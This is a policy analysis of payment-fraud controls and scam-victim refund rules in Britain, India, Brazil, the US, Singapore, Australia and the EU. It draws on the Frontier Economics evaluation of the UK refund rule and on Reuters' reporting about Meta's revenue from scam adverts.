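In August 2026, Indian media reported that a 67-year-old man in Kolkata had heard what seemed to be an acquaintance's voice asking for help with a hospital emergency. Seth (2026), in *When your voice is no longer proof*, writes that the man sent 95,990 rupees in less than an hour, before contacting the real acquaintance. India has a national helpline, 1930, for such cases. Operators pass each report to the banks involved, which try to freeze the money as it moves from one account to the next.

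The government says that this system had saved more than 111 billion rupees by 30 June 2026, across over 3.28 million complaints. That is about 34,000 rupees per complaint. Dividing the total by the 225 billion rupees that Indians lost to cyber-fraud in 2025 would not give a recovery rate, because the savings cover several years. Victims may also wait a long time to receive money that a bank has frozen. Still, the total is far larger than any savings credibly attributed to name checks.

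Brazil built a return procedure into Pix in 2021. A victim complains to her bank, which asks the receiving bank to freeze the money and, if the complaint proves valid, send it back. At first the procedure covered only the first account that received the money, so a gang could defeat it by immediately moving the money to another. Since early 2026, banks have had to trace the money into later accounts.

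International recovery is possible too. Fideuram got back more than half of its money, but a grandmother doesn't have a private bank's contacts.

### Objections to slowing payments

These controls can cut people off from their own money. A consumer organisation told Frontier Economics that account freezes and delays had further harmed a fraud victim who could hardly leave home and relied on online banking. Jones and colleagues warn that too much friction may drive people away from regulated banks altogether. They cite a survey in which many Malaysians said they wouldn't open an account if the identity checks were too difficult.

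Frontier Economics concluded that the risk of British banks shutting out honest customers was limited, partly because several large banks expected no material effect on access. People who had lost their accounts might have judged the risk differently. Jones and colleagues suggest that governments track who loses access as well as how much fraud falls, and make sure people can challenge mistakes.

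Others object that adults have a right to spend their money unwisely. Scoop's *Fraud Check Delays Well Worth The Inconvenience, Says Banking Ombudsman* describes a New Zealander who wanted to buy gold with $500,000 from his account. His bank suspected a scam and would not send the money, and he complained that the delay had made the gold more expensive. The ombudsman found that the bank was entitled to refuse while it checked.

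Autonomy is a weaker objection when the customer has been deceived about whom she is paying. The grandmother wants to help her grandson, and the transfer wouldn't help him. A short hold that ends with her own decision respects her more than a 30-day police order does. But banks can be crude in choosing whom to protect. One firm told Frontier Economics that it focused on customers who were "not very tech savvy" and older people with large balances. Many people in their eighties have excellent judgment and would resent being asked extra questions because of their age.

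Delays cause the most practical difficulty when payments are urgent, especially for businesses. A delayed transfer can hold up wages or the purchase of a building. Frontier Economics found relatively few complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service about delays, and the number of Faster Payments grew by 12% in the year after the refund rule began. Delays may still cause harm, because most people have no better way to pay and many don't bother to complain. In Britain, a bank that uses the longer hold must cover any interest or charges that the delay causes, but not a lost sale.

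Customers can avoid some delays by adding payees in advance. If the grandmother has already added her grandson's real account, she can send him money quickly in a real emergency. A request to pay any other account would then stand out to both her and the bank.

### Payments that escape the checks

A fraudster who knows about these controls will ask for money in a form that avoids them, such as cash. The bank then sees only a withdrawal, with no receiving account to check or freeze, and a courier can collect the money within the hour. A teller can still ask what the money is for, but the victim may use a cash machine instead.

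Gift cards are even more convenient for the fraudster, because the victim can read him the codes over the phone. To her bank, the purchase looks like an ordinary card payment to a supermarket. A cashier who notices an anxious customer buying £1,000 of gift cards is best placed to intervene, and the shop could help by limiting how many it sells at once.

Cryptocurrency payments are harder still to deal with, because nobody can reverse a completed transfer and the receiving wallet may not belong to any bank's customer. A bank can act earlier, when its customer sends money to an exchange. One British firm told Frontier Economics that it had resisted "blunt restrictions" on particular kinds of payment but had eventually limited the value of outgoing cryptocurrency and international payments. Such limits also affect people making deliberate investments.

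The fraudster might also persuade the grandmother to open an account at a cryptocurrency exchange, transfer her savings there and then send them on to him. Confirmation of Payee would report a match on the first transfer, because both accounts are hers, and after one small payment the exchange would no longer be a new payee. The official British definition of an APP scam covers only payments to an account that the victim doesn't control. Her bank may therefore treat the first transfer as an ordinary payment, even though it is the last one the bank can stop.

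## Making banks refund scam victims

Sometimes the grandmother's payment goes through despite every check. In Britain, whether a victim like her got the money back used to depend largely on which bank she used. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most people who lose money to an APP scam within the country. This also gives the firms a financial reason to stop the fraud. The rule applies however the fraudster deceived the victim, so the grandmother doesn't have to prove that the voice was a clone.

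### What the rule requires

The rule covers individuals, businesses with fewer than ten employees, and small charities. It applies to Faster Payments, and the Bank of England has a similar rule for CHAPS, the system for large same-day transfers. Under the procedure Frontier Economics describes, the victim reports the scam to her own bank, which must tell the receiving bank within two hours. Her bank normally has five business days to refund her, but it can pause this deadline to gather information and take up to 35. The receiving bank then pays half the cost.

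A bank doesn't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim, and it may deduct an excess of up to £100. If the grandmother lost £8,000 and her bank deducted the full excess, she would get back £7,900 and each bank would pay £3,950.

Her bank can refuse a refund if she failed to meet a standard of caution through gross negligence, which means much more than an ordinary mistake. The standard requires her to consider clear warnings that a payment is probably a scam, report the scam promptly and within 13 months of the last payment, answer the bank's reasonable questions, and agree to a police report if the bank asks for one. The bank can't apply this standard or the excess to a vulnerable customer whose circumstances made it materially harder for her to protect herself.

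Many losses fall outside the rule. It doesn't cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, or disputes with a genuine seller about poor goods. Transfers between a victim's own accounts qualify only if the evidence shows that she didn't control the receiving account. Cash and gift cards don't qualify because they don't go through the two payment systems. Most companies aren't covered either, so a firm with 50 employees can't claim if a scammer uses a clone of the chief executive's voice to trick a finance clerk into sending money.

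### Who gains by stopping a scam

Many large banks had already promised to refund victims under a voluntary code that began in 2019. In 2023 the code's signatories refunded 68% of what their customers lost to APP scams, while other firms (excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee) refunded 17%. The victim's bank generally paid these refunds, and the receiving bank paid nothing, even though it had opened the mule account.

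The table applies those averages to a £1,000 scam. The last column assumes that the victim now gets a full refund with no excess.

| Firm | Average cost before the rule | Cost under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sending bank that had signed the code | £680 | £500 |
| Sending bank that had not signed | £170 | £500 |
| Receiving bank | £0 | £500 |

The change affects receiving banks most, because they now lose money if they let a mule open an account. Sending banks that hadn't signed the code also have much more to lose than before. But a signatory that used to refund most losses on its own now splits the cost with the receiving bank, so it has slightly less to gain from stopping an outgoing payment. Frontier Economics recognised this possibility when it planned its evaluation.

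Splitting the cost of refunds also means that neither bank saves the full amount when it prevents a scam. Suppose a receiving bank could stop £1 million of scams a year with software that costs £600,000 a year. The country as a whole would benefit from the software, but the bank would save only £500,000 in refunds, which is less than the software costs. Charging the receiving bank the full loss would give it a reason to buy the software, but the sending bank would then have no financial reason to question the grandmother's payment.

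Banks have even less incentive to prevent scams if victims don't ask for refunds. In a January 2025 survey by the regulator, only 51% of recent APP scam victims had tried to get a refund. Many of the others hadn't known they could or thought the money was gone. People who lose large sums are probably more likely to claim, so banks would save less money than that figure suggests.

A refund takes nothing from the fraudster. In the rule's first year, sending banks recovered some money in 28% of the claims that qualified for a refund, and 16% of the total value of those claims. Frontier Economics had no comparable figures from before the rule, so it couldn't tell whether recovery had improved. The rule reduces crime only if it leads banks to stop more payments or close more mule accounts.

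### How American law differs

American law protects the grandmother much less. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, the federal rule that implements it, limit what consumers can lose through unauthorised electronic transfers. For example, someone who reports a stolen bank card within two business days of discovering the theft is liable for at most $50.

A transfer counts as unauthorised only if somebody else made it without the customer's authority. If a fraudster calls the grandmother in her grandson's cloned voice, tricks her into giving him her card or passcode, and then moves the money himself, she is generally protected. But if he uses the same call to persuade her to make the transfer herself, she generally isn't, and the Act doesn't require her bank to refund her.

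An American bank may still choose to refund a scam victim, and it has its reputation to consider. But unlike a British bank, it usually doesn't save the cost of a refund when it stops a payment that she would have made herself.

### What happened to losses in Britain

The Payment Systems Regulator introduced the rule and commissioned Frontier Economics to evaluate the rule's first year. Frontier's July 2026 report draws on data from 23 payment firms, 15 responses to a voluntary survey, and interviews with 25 firms and other organisations. Frontier estimated losses across the whole market by scaling up data from 19 firms that together handle 95% of Faster Payments.

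The consultants dated each scam by when the victim paid. Victims of recent scams may not have reported them yet, which would make the latest months look better than they were. The consultants therefore counted only scams reported within six months, for every month in the study. For 2023, that captured about 80% of the value of all scams reported by the time the firms supplied their data.

They compared April to December 2023 with the year from October 2024. They treated the nine months in between as a separate period, because firms already knew the final rules and were preparing for them. Losses also peak every summer, and the later period included a whole summer and the months on either side of it. The consultants allowed for this with a regression, a statistical method that estimates several influences at once:

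monthly losses = level in 2023 + change while firms prepared + change after the rule + summer effects + random variation

After the rule, losses fell by an estimated £6.1 million a month, or £73 million a year. They were about 21% lower than in 2023. Frontier Economics shows that the result depends somewhat on the consultants' choices.

| Choice | Estimated monthly fall |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | £6.1 million |
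| Preparation began about three months earlier | £7.0 million |
| Preparation began about three months later | £5.5 million |
| Allowance for July only | £7.2 million |
| No allowance for summer | £7.7 million |

Every version shows a substantial fall. Losses also fell as a share of the money people sent, from £181 to £116 per £1 million.

The evidence that the number of scams fell is weaker. Victims made an average of 39,600 scam payments a month before the rule and 34,700 after it, which the consultants convert to about 34,800 fewer scams a year. But the monthly number began climbing in April 2025 and reached 44,600 in June, above the 2023 peak. Most of the increase came from purchase scams, in which the victim pays for goods that never arrive. Some firms also said that fraudsters had started asking victims for several small payments because banks had got better at spotting large ones.

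Impersonation scams, the type closest to a call in a cloned voice, accounted for 28% of losses in April 2023, and their value fell clearly after that. The consultants couldn't apply the six-month limit to individual types of scam, so part of that fall may reflect late reports. Reports of scammers posing as one bank fell by more than 70% because the bank introduced new detection rules and a message in its app that tells customers whether it is really calling them.

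### How much money victims got back

The share of losses that banks refunded rose from 54% before the rule to 65% in the first nine months of 2025. It rose from 64% to 73% at firms that had signed the old code, and from 16% to 35% at the others. The total is still well below 100% because it includes many losses the rule doesn't cover.

The Payment Systems Regulator says that firms are refunding 97% of claims within the rule's scope, but this measures compliance and leaves out victims whose losses don't qualify. UK Finance's figures for personal accounts show that victims got back 68% of their losses in 2023, 60% in 2024 and 64% in 2025, so the share was no larger after the rule than in 2023. Frontier Economics, which estimates an 11-point rise for the whole market, attributes the difference mainly to how each source treats cryptocurrency, transfers within one bank, and recovered money. It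 had to use different datasets for refunds before and after the rule. The improvement it found at firms outside the old code is large enough to be believable despite this, but the rise for the whole market is less certain.

A victim's chance of a refund still depends on her bank. Individual firms refunded between 21% and 94% of losses, partly because some have more customers who send money to cryptocurrency exchanges and partly because they record claims differently. Firms also differ in how strictly they judge whether a customer was careful enough. Overall, they rejected about 3% of claims by value for this reason, but one firm rejected 28% and most large firms rejected almost none. If a fraudster had coached the grandmother to dismiss her bank's warning, her refund might depend on which bank she used.

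Firms also disagree about who is vulnerable. Some classed 2% of claimants as vulnerable and others as many as 38%. In July 2026 the regulator said it would consult before the end of the year on how to make firms apply the rule more consistently.

The £85,000 limit on refunds has cost victims less than the regulator predicted. The regulator had first proposed a limit of £415,000. In the first year, only 108 of the claims that qualified for a refund exceeded £85,000, and firms voluntarily paid about a third of the £8.2 million above that limit. The higher limit would have given victims another £4.9 million, compared with the £30 million a year that the regulator had predicted. The amount victims lose because of the lower limit may grow as people discover long-running investment scams, which tend to involve large sums.

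### Did refunds make people careless?

Some banks had warned of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the loss. One told Frontier Economics that a customer buying expensive trainers from a stranger on Facebook Marketplace would no longer check the seller.

The evidence that refunds make people careless is thin. The share of claims from people who had claimed before kept rising after the rule took effect, but no faster than it had before. In the January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the rule, and people are unlikely to take risks because of a refund they have never heard of. Banks most expected carelessness in purchase scams, and the number of payments in those scams did rise by more than 10%. But fraudsters also had a reason to switch to small sums, which banks find hard to detect, so the increase doesn't show that buyers became less careful.

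Moral hazard is an even weaker objection in the grandmother's case, because she thinks she is helping her grandson and isn't knowingly taking a risk with the bank's money. A refund also doesn't undo the experience. In the regulator's survey, 85% of victims reported some lasting effect, and 49% said they trusted other people less.

A dishonest customer could also invent a scam and claim a refund. Firms rejected only 0.5% of claims by value for this reason, but it is hard to prove that a claim is false within the time limits. Suspected cases at 18 firms rose from about 1,500 a quarter to 2,600 after the rule. All of the increase came from medium and large firms outside the old code, so it may reflect a problem at a few companies.

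The rule has meant more questions, delays and frozen accounts for honest customers. The extent of this is unknown, because the firms gave the consultants no comparable figures on how many genuine payments they had held. One Open Banking payment provider, whose service lets people pay a shop directly from their bank account, said the share of customers completing a payment fell by about ten percentage points after one firm began asking first-time payers to use a card reader.

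### Why reported losses rose

UK Finance's annual totals seem to contradict the evaluation, with APP losses rising 19%, from £484 million in 2024 to £576 million in 2025. Losses reached £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

The main difference is that UK Finance counts a loss when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays. If someone put money into a fake investment in June 2024 and discovered the fraud in December 2025, Frontier Economics would place the loss before the rule and UK Finance would place it after. Such delays are common. A company that helps victims make claims examined 594 investment cases and found that the average delay may be as long as 18 months.

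Investment scams accounted for roughly two-thirds of the £92 million rise in total APP losses in 2025. Professional Adviser's *Advisers need 'robust' scam protections as investment fraud losses hit £221m* (2026) reports that investment scam losses rose by 40%, which implies an increase of about £63 million.

However, even excluding investment scams, UK Finance's domestic consumer claims were 21% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. The evaluation's own data shows a 20% rise when the consultants sort it by the date of the claim. They rightly take this as a sign that the two sources agree, but the agreement doesn't fully explain how claims could rise so much while scams were falling.

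As a rough calculation, suppose that before the rule, £80 of every £100 in claims came from scams less than six months old and £20 from older ones. If claims for the newer scams fell by 21%, to £63, and total claims rose to £120, the delays would have to explain why claims for older scams nearly tripled, from £20 to £57. That seems a lot, particularly with investment scams left out.

Some of the gap may come from the data. The consultants had no claims data for October to December 2025 and assumed that the figures matched those for July to September, when losses are usually high. Fraud may also have started to rise again late in the first year, as the number of scam payments did. If so, the average fall of 21% would be real but would overstate how much lower losses were by the end of that year.

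The delay explanation will get easier to test. By 2027, most newly closed claims should involve scams that happened after the rule began. If UK Finance's figures for domestic scams are still rising by then, old cases can't be the main reason.

### Did the rule cause the fall?

The refund rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no similar firms without the rule to compare them with. It also rejected comparisons with other countries because fraud depends too much on local conditions. Instead, it looked for signs that firms had responded to the new incentives.

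The clearest sign is that fraud fell most at the firms where it had been worst. Before the rule, customers' accounts at the worst-affected firms received 25 to 40 times as much scam money per pound of payments as those at the least-affected firms.

| Firms, by rate before the rule | Change in inbound fraud rate | Change in outbound fraud rate |
|---|---|---|
| Five highest | Down 52% to 94% | Down 43% to 88% |
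| Five lowest | Down by at most 23%, with no fall at some | From down 36% to up 64% |

The rule should produce this pattern, because firms with a lot of fraud had the most to lose under it. But regression to the mean could also explain part of the pattern. A firm may have one of the highest rates partly because it had a bad year, perhaps after a gang found a weakness in its checks, and its rate will probably fall the next year even if it does nothing.

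Suppose a firm's rate is £500 per £1 million and the average is £100. If a fifth of the excess was bad luck, the rate should fall to £420, a drop of 16%. Luck would have to account for 65% of the excess to produce a 52% drop on its own. A 94% drop would take the rate to £30, far below the average, and regression to the mean wouldn't normally do that. It is therefore a poor explanation for the largest falls, but it could have exaggerated all of them.

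The consultants could check this with the data they already have. They could identify the worst firms from the April to August 2023 data, then measure each firm's starting rate from September to December. A firm that was merely unlucky in the summer would already have improved by the autumn, so its recovery wouldn't count as an effect of the rule.

Other changes are harder to rule out, especially the extension of Confirmation of Payee to more firms in 2023 and 2024. Frontier Economics argues that the check had already had most of its effect, because the largest banks had used it since 2020 and it covered around 90% of payments. That argument is reasonable for the total but less convincing for the firms with the worst rates, which were mostly outside the old code and may have adopted the check late. Some of these firms also had weak defences that they might have improved anyway.

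The interviews provide better evidence that the rule mattered. One firm outside the code said that the prospect of paying refunds had led its chief executive to review its defences, and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". It introduced new detection software, put more risky payments on hold and monitored incoming money more closely. Its losses were about half what it had forecast. A firm that had signed the code said the rule had only sped up some of its plans. Several signatories already had anti-fraud programmes, but they also reported doing more about mule accounts, for which the rule had made them liable.

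These accounts fit the incentives closely, so the rule probably caused a good part of the fall, though how much is unknown. The regulator claimed more than its consultants did when it announced that losses had fallen by £73 million a year "due to the policy". That figure is the whole difference between the two periods, including any part of the fall that had other causes.

### Did the benefits exceed the costs?

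The rule cost firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, not counting refunds. They spent about three-quarters of this on detecting and preventing fraud, and the rest on handling claims, disputes and reports. The estimate comes from 17 firms, which found it hard to separate the cost of the rule from the cost of work they would have done anyway.

Total refunds hardly changed, because banks were refunding a larger share of a smaller loss. But the change in annual refunds varied by firm, from a fall of £14 million to a rise of £18 million. One firm's increase equalled 2.6% of its revenue.

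If the rule caused the whole £73 million fall, it produced a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year. Higher refunds don't add to this total, because they move a loss from the victim to the banks without making it smaller. The calculation leaves out the burden on honest customers, which the regulator estimated before the rule began at £6 million to £25 million a year. With that burden included, the result ranges from a net cost of £8 million a year to a net benefit of £23 million.

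#### Scams that moved abroad

Displacement to foreign accounts could change the result more. Consumers' losses to scams that sent money abroad were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The refund rule does not cover these payments, so a gang whose British mule accounts kept closing would have had good reason to use foreign ones.

The table shows how the calculation changes if the rule caused all of that increase. The last row adds £18 million for scams that victims hadn't reported within six months, assuming these fell as much as the others.

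| What the calculation includes | Reduction in losses | Net benefit after firms' costs |
|---|---|---|
| Measured fall | £73 million | £17 million to £29 million |
| Measured fall, less the rise in international scams | £34 million | −£22 million to −£10 million |
| The same, plus the assumed fall in late-reported scams | £52 million | −£4 million to £8 million |

With full displacement, the measured benefits no longer cover the costs. Counting only the measured fall, the rule's benefits equal its costs if displacement explains 44% to 74% of the increase in international scams, depending on what firms actually spent. Most interviewees thought fraudsters had moved at least some of their activity, but none could say how much. The £18 million is the least certain figure in the table because no one had yet observed those scams.

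None of these figures includes a monetary value for distress. Based on the regulator's survey, if 34,800 fewer scams took place each year, about 29,600 people avoided lasting effects such as anxiety or a loss of trust. Someone who considers that important could reasonably support the rule even if it only broke even financially.

#### Cryptocurrency

Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose even more, from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. It would be wrong to subtract this increase as well, because many firms already included such payments in the data behind the £73 million fall. Subtracting it would count those firms' cryptocurrency losses twice.

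A few firms did leave them out, so the calculation probably misses some of the shift to cryptocurrency. The timing is only limited evidence that the rule caused the increase. These losses were already growing in 2023, grew faster while firms were preparing for the rule, and fell slightly after it took effect. The estimate is also rough because it comes from 13 firms that handle little more than half of Faster Payments.

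#### What would have happened without the rule?

All these calculations assume that fraud would have stayed at its 2023 level without the rule. Frontier Economics thinks it would probably have grown, because people make more payments online and AI gives fraudsters better tools. If so, the rule prevented more than the estimated £73 million of losses.

The scams that the consultants measured cost about £350 million a year before the rule. If those losses would otherwise have grown by only 3% to 6%, the rule covered its costs, even if the whole rise in international scams was displacement. If they would have grown as fast as the value of Faster Payments, the rule and the other changes of that period together prevented about £140 million of losses a year, almost twice the headline figure.

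There is no firm evidence for either assumption. Consumers' APP losses fell from £485 million in 2022 to £460 million in 2023, before the rule and while cloning tools were improving. Even without the rule, banks would have kept strengthening their defences, and the wider use of name checks would have stopped some scams. Better AI may still have increased fraud, but the British data doesn't record whether fraudsters used AI. If AI caused some of the growth in international scams, less of that growth was displacement, which is another reason to view the rule more favourably.

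## Extending liability to platforms and telephone companies

Britain's refund rule makes two banks pay for a scam that may have started on a social network and continued over a telephone line. The platform and the telephone company pay nothing, even if one of them could have stopped the scam earlier. Several governments want such companies to cover some of the loss.

### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

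The economic argument is that a loss should fall on whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost, because that party will then pay for any prevention that costs less than the loss. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea for accidents, and economists call that party the least-cost avoider. A bank sees only the last step of a scam, by which time the victim may have spent weeks talking to a fake investment adviser she found through an advert.

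Suppose fake investment adverts cost victims £1,000,000 a year. A platform could prevent 60% of the losses by spending £100,000 on checking who its advertisers are. Banks could prevent 50% for £300,000, and telephone companies 20% for £150,000. The table shows the result if the law makes one of them bear all the losses.

| Who bears the losses | Spending on prevention | Remaining losses | Total cost |
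|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | £0 | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Telephone companies | £150,000 | £800,000 | £950,000 |
| Banks | £300,000 | £500,000 | £800,000 |
| Platform | £100,000 | £400,000 | £500,000 |

The platform can prevent the losses at the lowest cost. In theory, banks that had to bear them could pay the platform to check its advertisers, but each bank would rather let the others pay.

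The case for holding platforms liable is strongest when they sold the fraudster an advert. It is weaker when a gang clones a man's voice to call his grandmother. The gang may need nothing from a social network except a genuine video of him, so the platform has nothing fraudulent to remove. The grandmother's bank or a telephone company can probably stop that scam at lower cost.

### Strict liability, fault and shared losses

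Under strict liability, a firm pays even if it did nothing wrong. This rewards any precaution that saves more than it costs, including ones no regulator has thought of. It also rewards firms for turning away honest customers who look risky. The British refund rule is close to strict liability for banks.

Under a fault-based duty, a firm pays only if it fell short of a standard. Once it meets the standard, it has little financial reason to do more, so the result depends on how well the regulator writes and updates the standard. Victims may also struggle to prove fault, because the evidence is in the firm's records.

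Sharing liability between firms can leave each with too little reason to act, as with the two British banks. If the platform in the example bore a third of the losses, the checks would save it £200,000, so it would pay for them if they cost £100,000 but not if they cost £250,000.

### The schemes in Singapore, Australia and the European Union

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on 16 December 2024. It assigns losses in an order that Fintech News Singapore calls a "waterfall". A bank that failed any of its duties bears the whole loss. If the bank met its duties but the telephone company didn't, the telephone company pays. The victim bears the loss only if both complied, as Malay Mail (2023) reported when regulators proposed the scheme.

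Suppose banks fail in their duties in 30% of cases and telephone companies independently fail in 20%. Banks would pay in 30% of cases, telephone companies in 14% and victims in 56%. Telephone companies would pay nothing in the 6% of cases where both failed, which slightly weakens their incentive to take care. According to The Asian Banker, the regulators gave telephone companies a supporting role because these companies carry the text messages that banks send to customers.

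Singapore's scheme covers only banks, some payment firms and mobile operators, so platforms pay nothing (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Shared Responsibility Framework for FIs, Telcos, and consumers for phishing scams*, 2024). It applies only to unauthorised transactions that result from phishing, according to the telecommunications regulator, IMDA (2023). Victims who made the transfer themselves may receive only a discretionary goodwill payment, according to *Singapore’s Shared Responsibility Framework* by GASA, an international anti-scam group.

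Australia's Scams Prevention Framework includes platforms. In May 2026 the government designated banking, telecommunications and key digital platforms as its first sectors, according to the Australian Treasury (2026). The plans described in GASA's *Australian Scam Prevention Framework* did not cover dating apps or online marketplaces. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), most duties are expected to start on 31 March 2027, though firms had to join an external dispute scheme from 1 September 2026.

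The Australian standard is fault-based. *Developing the Scams Prevention Framework*, by the law firm Corrs, explains that firms must take "reasonable steps" against scams. Gilbert + Tobin, another law firm, reports penalties of up to A$50 million per contravention and a right for victims to sue for damages. The government has also proposed automatically refunding verified losses below A$3,000 without a full investigation. This would bring small claims close to strict liability, which makes sense because investigating three companies could cost more than the victim lost.

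Consumer groups think the framework is too weak. In a joint submission, Consumer Action (2026) warned that if the framework stayed on its current course, victims would have "no chance at compensation or recovery".

The European Union's payment services regulation makes banks, other payment firms and online platforms liable for some scams. If a scammer poses as an employee of a customer's bank, the bank must refund the customer in full, provided that she reports the fraud to the police and the bank. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, an online platform must compensate a bank that has refunded a victim if the platform failed to remove fraudulent content that someone had reported to it. For other scams, a payment firm is liable if it lacked suitable anti-fraud measures (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Both the paying and the receiving firm must monitor transactions (PwC Legal,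 2026).

The regulation isn't law yet. The Council, which represents national governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, but Parliament still has to vote again (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). In *RegRally Insights* (2026), Ecovis expects the rules to apply about 21 months after publication. If they were published in January 2027, victims couldn't rely on them until about October 2028.

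### Fines in Europe and immunity in America

Other laws regulate platforms without giving victims a right to a refund. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to reduce the risk of illegal content, including fraud, and lets the regulator Ofcom fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The largest services will also have duties on fraudulent adverts, but these depend on a further code of practice. The Act exempts live voice calls between two people, so it wouldn't cover a WhatsApp call from the fake grandson.

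The EU's Digital Services Act also relies on fines. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam adverts, including some with AI-generated images of public figures. The Commission suggested that Meta verify advertisers and exchange warnings with banks. If the Commission confirms the finding, it could fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Meta "firmly" rejected the finding, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

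In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what other people post, including adverts. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), however, a federal appeals court let users pursue a claim that Meta had broken its contractual promises about scam adverts, though Section 230 blocked their other claims. MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026) reports that three more users sued Meta over cryptocurrency scam adverts in September 2026.

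Americans reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media, up from $0.26 billion in 2020, according to FTC figures in Xcelcor's *What did the EU find about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram?* (2026).

### One £5,000 call under each law

Suppose a gang finds the grandmother through her grandson's public profile, clones his voice from a video posted there and calls her from a spoofed number. She sends £5,000 to a mule account in her own country. The table assumes that the scheme in each row applies to her and is fully in force.

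| Law | Who bears the £5,000 |
|---|---|
| UK refund rule | Each bank pays £2,450 and she loses £100, if her bank deducts the full excess |
| UK Online Safety Act | She gets no refund under this Act, though Ofcom could fine a platform that broke its duties |
| Singapore | She does, because she made the transfer herself |
| Australia | Any bank, telephone company or platform that failed to take reasonable steps and so caused the loss; otherwise she does |
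| EU payment regulation | Her bank, if its anti-fraud measures were inadequate; otherwise she does |
| United States | She generally does |

Only the Australian scheme could make the telephone company compensate her for the spoofed number. Suppose an investigation found that the receiving bank had ignored obvious signs of a mule account and that the telephone company had ignored warnings about the gang's calls. If they split the loss 70 to 30, the bank would pay £3,500 and the telephone company £1,500. The platform would probably pay nothing under any of the schemes, because the grandson's profile was genuine.

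Small changes to the story alter the result. If the caller had posed as her bank, the EU rule would entitle her to a full refund. If she had instead followed a link in a text message and the fraudster had moved the money himself, Singapore's scheme might make her bank or mobile operator pay. If the gang had reached her through a fake profile that an EU platform had failed to remove after a warning, the platform would owe money, but only once her bank had refunded her.

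### What platforms earn from scam adverts

The best evidence on platforms' incentives comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters obtained. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces Reuters' articles on them. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10.1% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods, including illegal gambling and banned medical products. According to another document, scam adverts with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year.

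Meta banned advertisers only when its software estimated at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud. It charged suspected fraudsters below that threshold more for their adverts. This should deter some of them, but it also means that Meta earns more from each scam advert it sells. According to another document, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue.

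Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the 10.1% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts. He declined to give a newer figure. He said that the 0.15% wasn't a hard limit, and that tests of the higher charges had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. He also said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months. That could mean there were fewer scams, but people may also stop reporting them if Meta doesn't act on their reports. In 2023, Meta's staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudulent messages.

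The documents also show why the size of a penalty matters. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, but it was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam adverts that carried the most legal risk. Verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue (about $7.9 billion in 2024), for a total of up to $9.9 billion. Meta estimated that liability for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it almost as much, up to $9.3 billion, so liability could change its decision where a $1 billion fine would not.

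Taiwan, for example, passed a law in 2023 that required platforms to verify financial advertisers, and Meta asked for more time. In 2024 regulators extended the requirement to all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advert. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, and Meta rushed to comply, according to a Reuters article that Carrier Management (2025) reprinted.

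#### Does checking advertisers reduce scams?

Meta's own tests found that verification immediately reduced scam adverts by as much as 29% in the places that required it, such as Taiwan and Singapore. Taiwan's government reports much larger falls, of 96% for investment scam adverts and 94% for adverts that impersonated someone, but Taiwan had also introduced software to scan adverts and a website where people could report them. The 29% figure is therefore the better guide to the effect of verification alone, though it is Meta's highest. Neither source measured how much less money victims lost.

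When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its software showed that advertiser's adverts more often in other countries. If verification removed 29 of every 100 scam adverts in one country but 20 of those reappeared elsewhere, the worldwide reduction would be only nine.

Fraudsters can also rent accounts from approved advertisers. A Reuters reporter bought access through resellers for $30 or less per account, after telling them he wanted to run banned adverts. His adverts for an impossible 10% weekly return reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. He couldn't choose Taiwan or Singapore because of their verification rules.

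In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta cut scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% of the company's Chinese advertising revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back at about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary. The episode suggests that a platform can prevent many scam adverts with tools it already has, which supports the case for making it bear some of the loss.

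### Objections to wider liability

A platform that has to compensate scam victims may remove honest adverts too. Suppose an advert earns the platform £200, and victims would lose £10,000 if it were a scam. Under strict liability, the platform would gain by removing the advert if the chance of fraud were above 2%. But if an honest advert is worth £700 to the platform and advertiser together, removal benefits society only when that chance is above about 6.5%. The platform would therefore remove adverts with a 2% to 6.5% chance of fraud, even though society would be better off keeping them.

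The EU's rule reduces this problem because a platform pays only after someone has warned it. However, a business could falsely report a rival's advert, and the platform's safest response would be to remove it. An appeal process would help, especially for political satire that uses a public figure's likeness.

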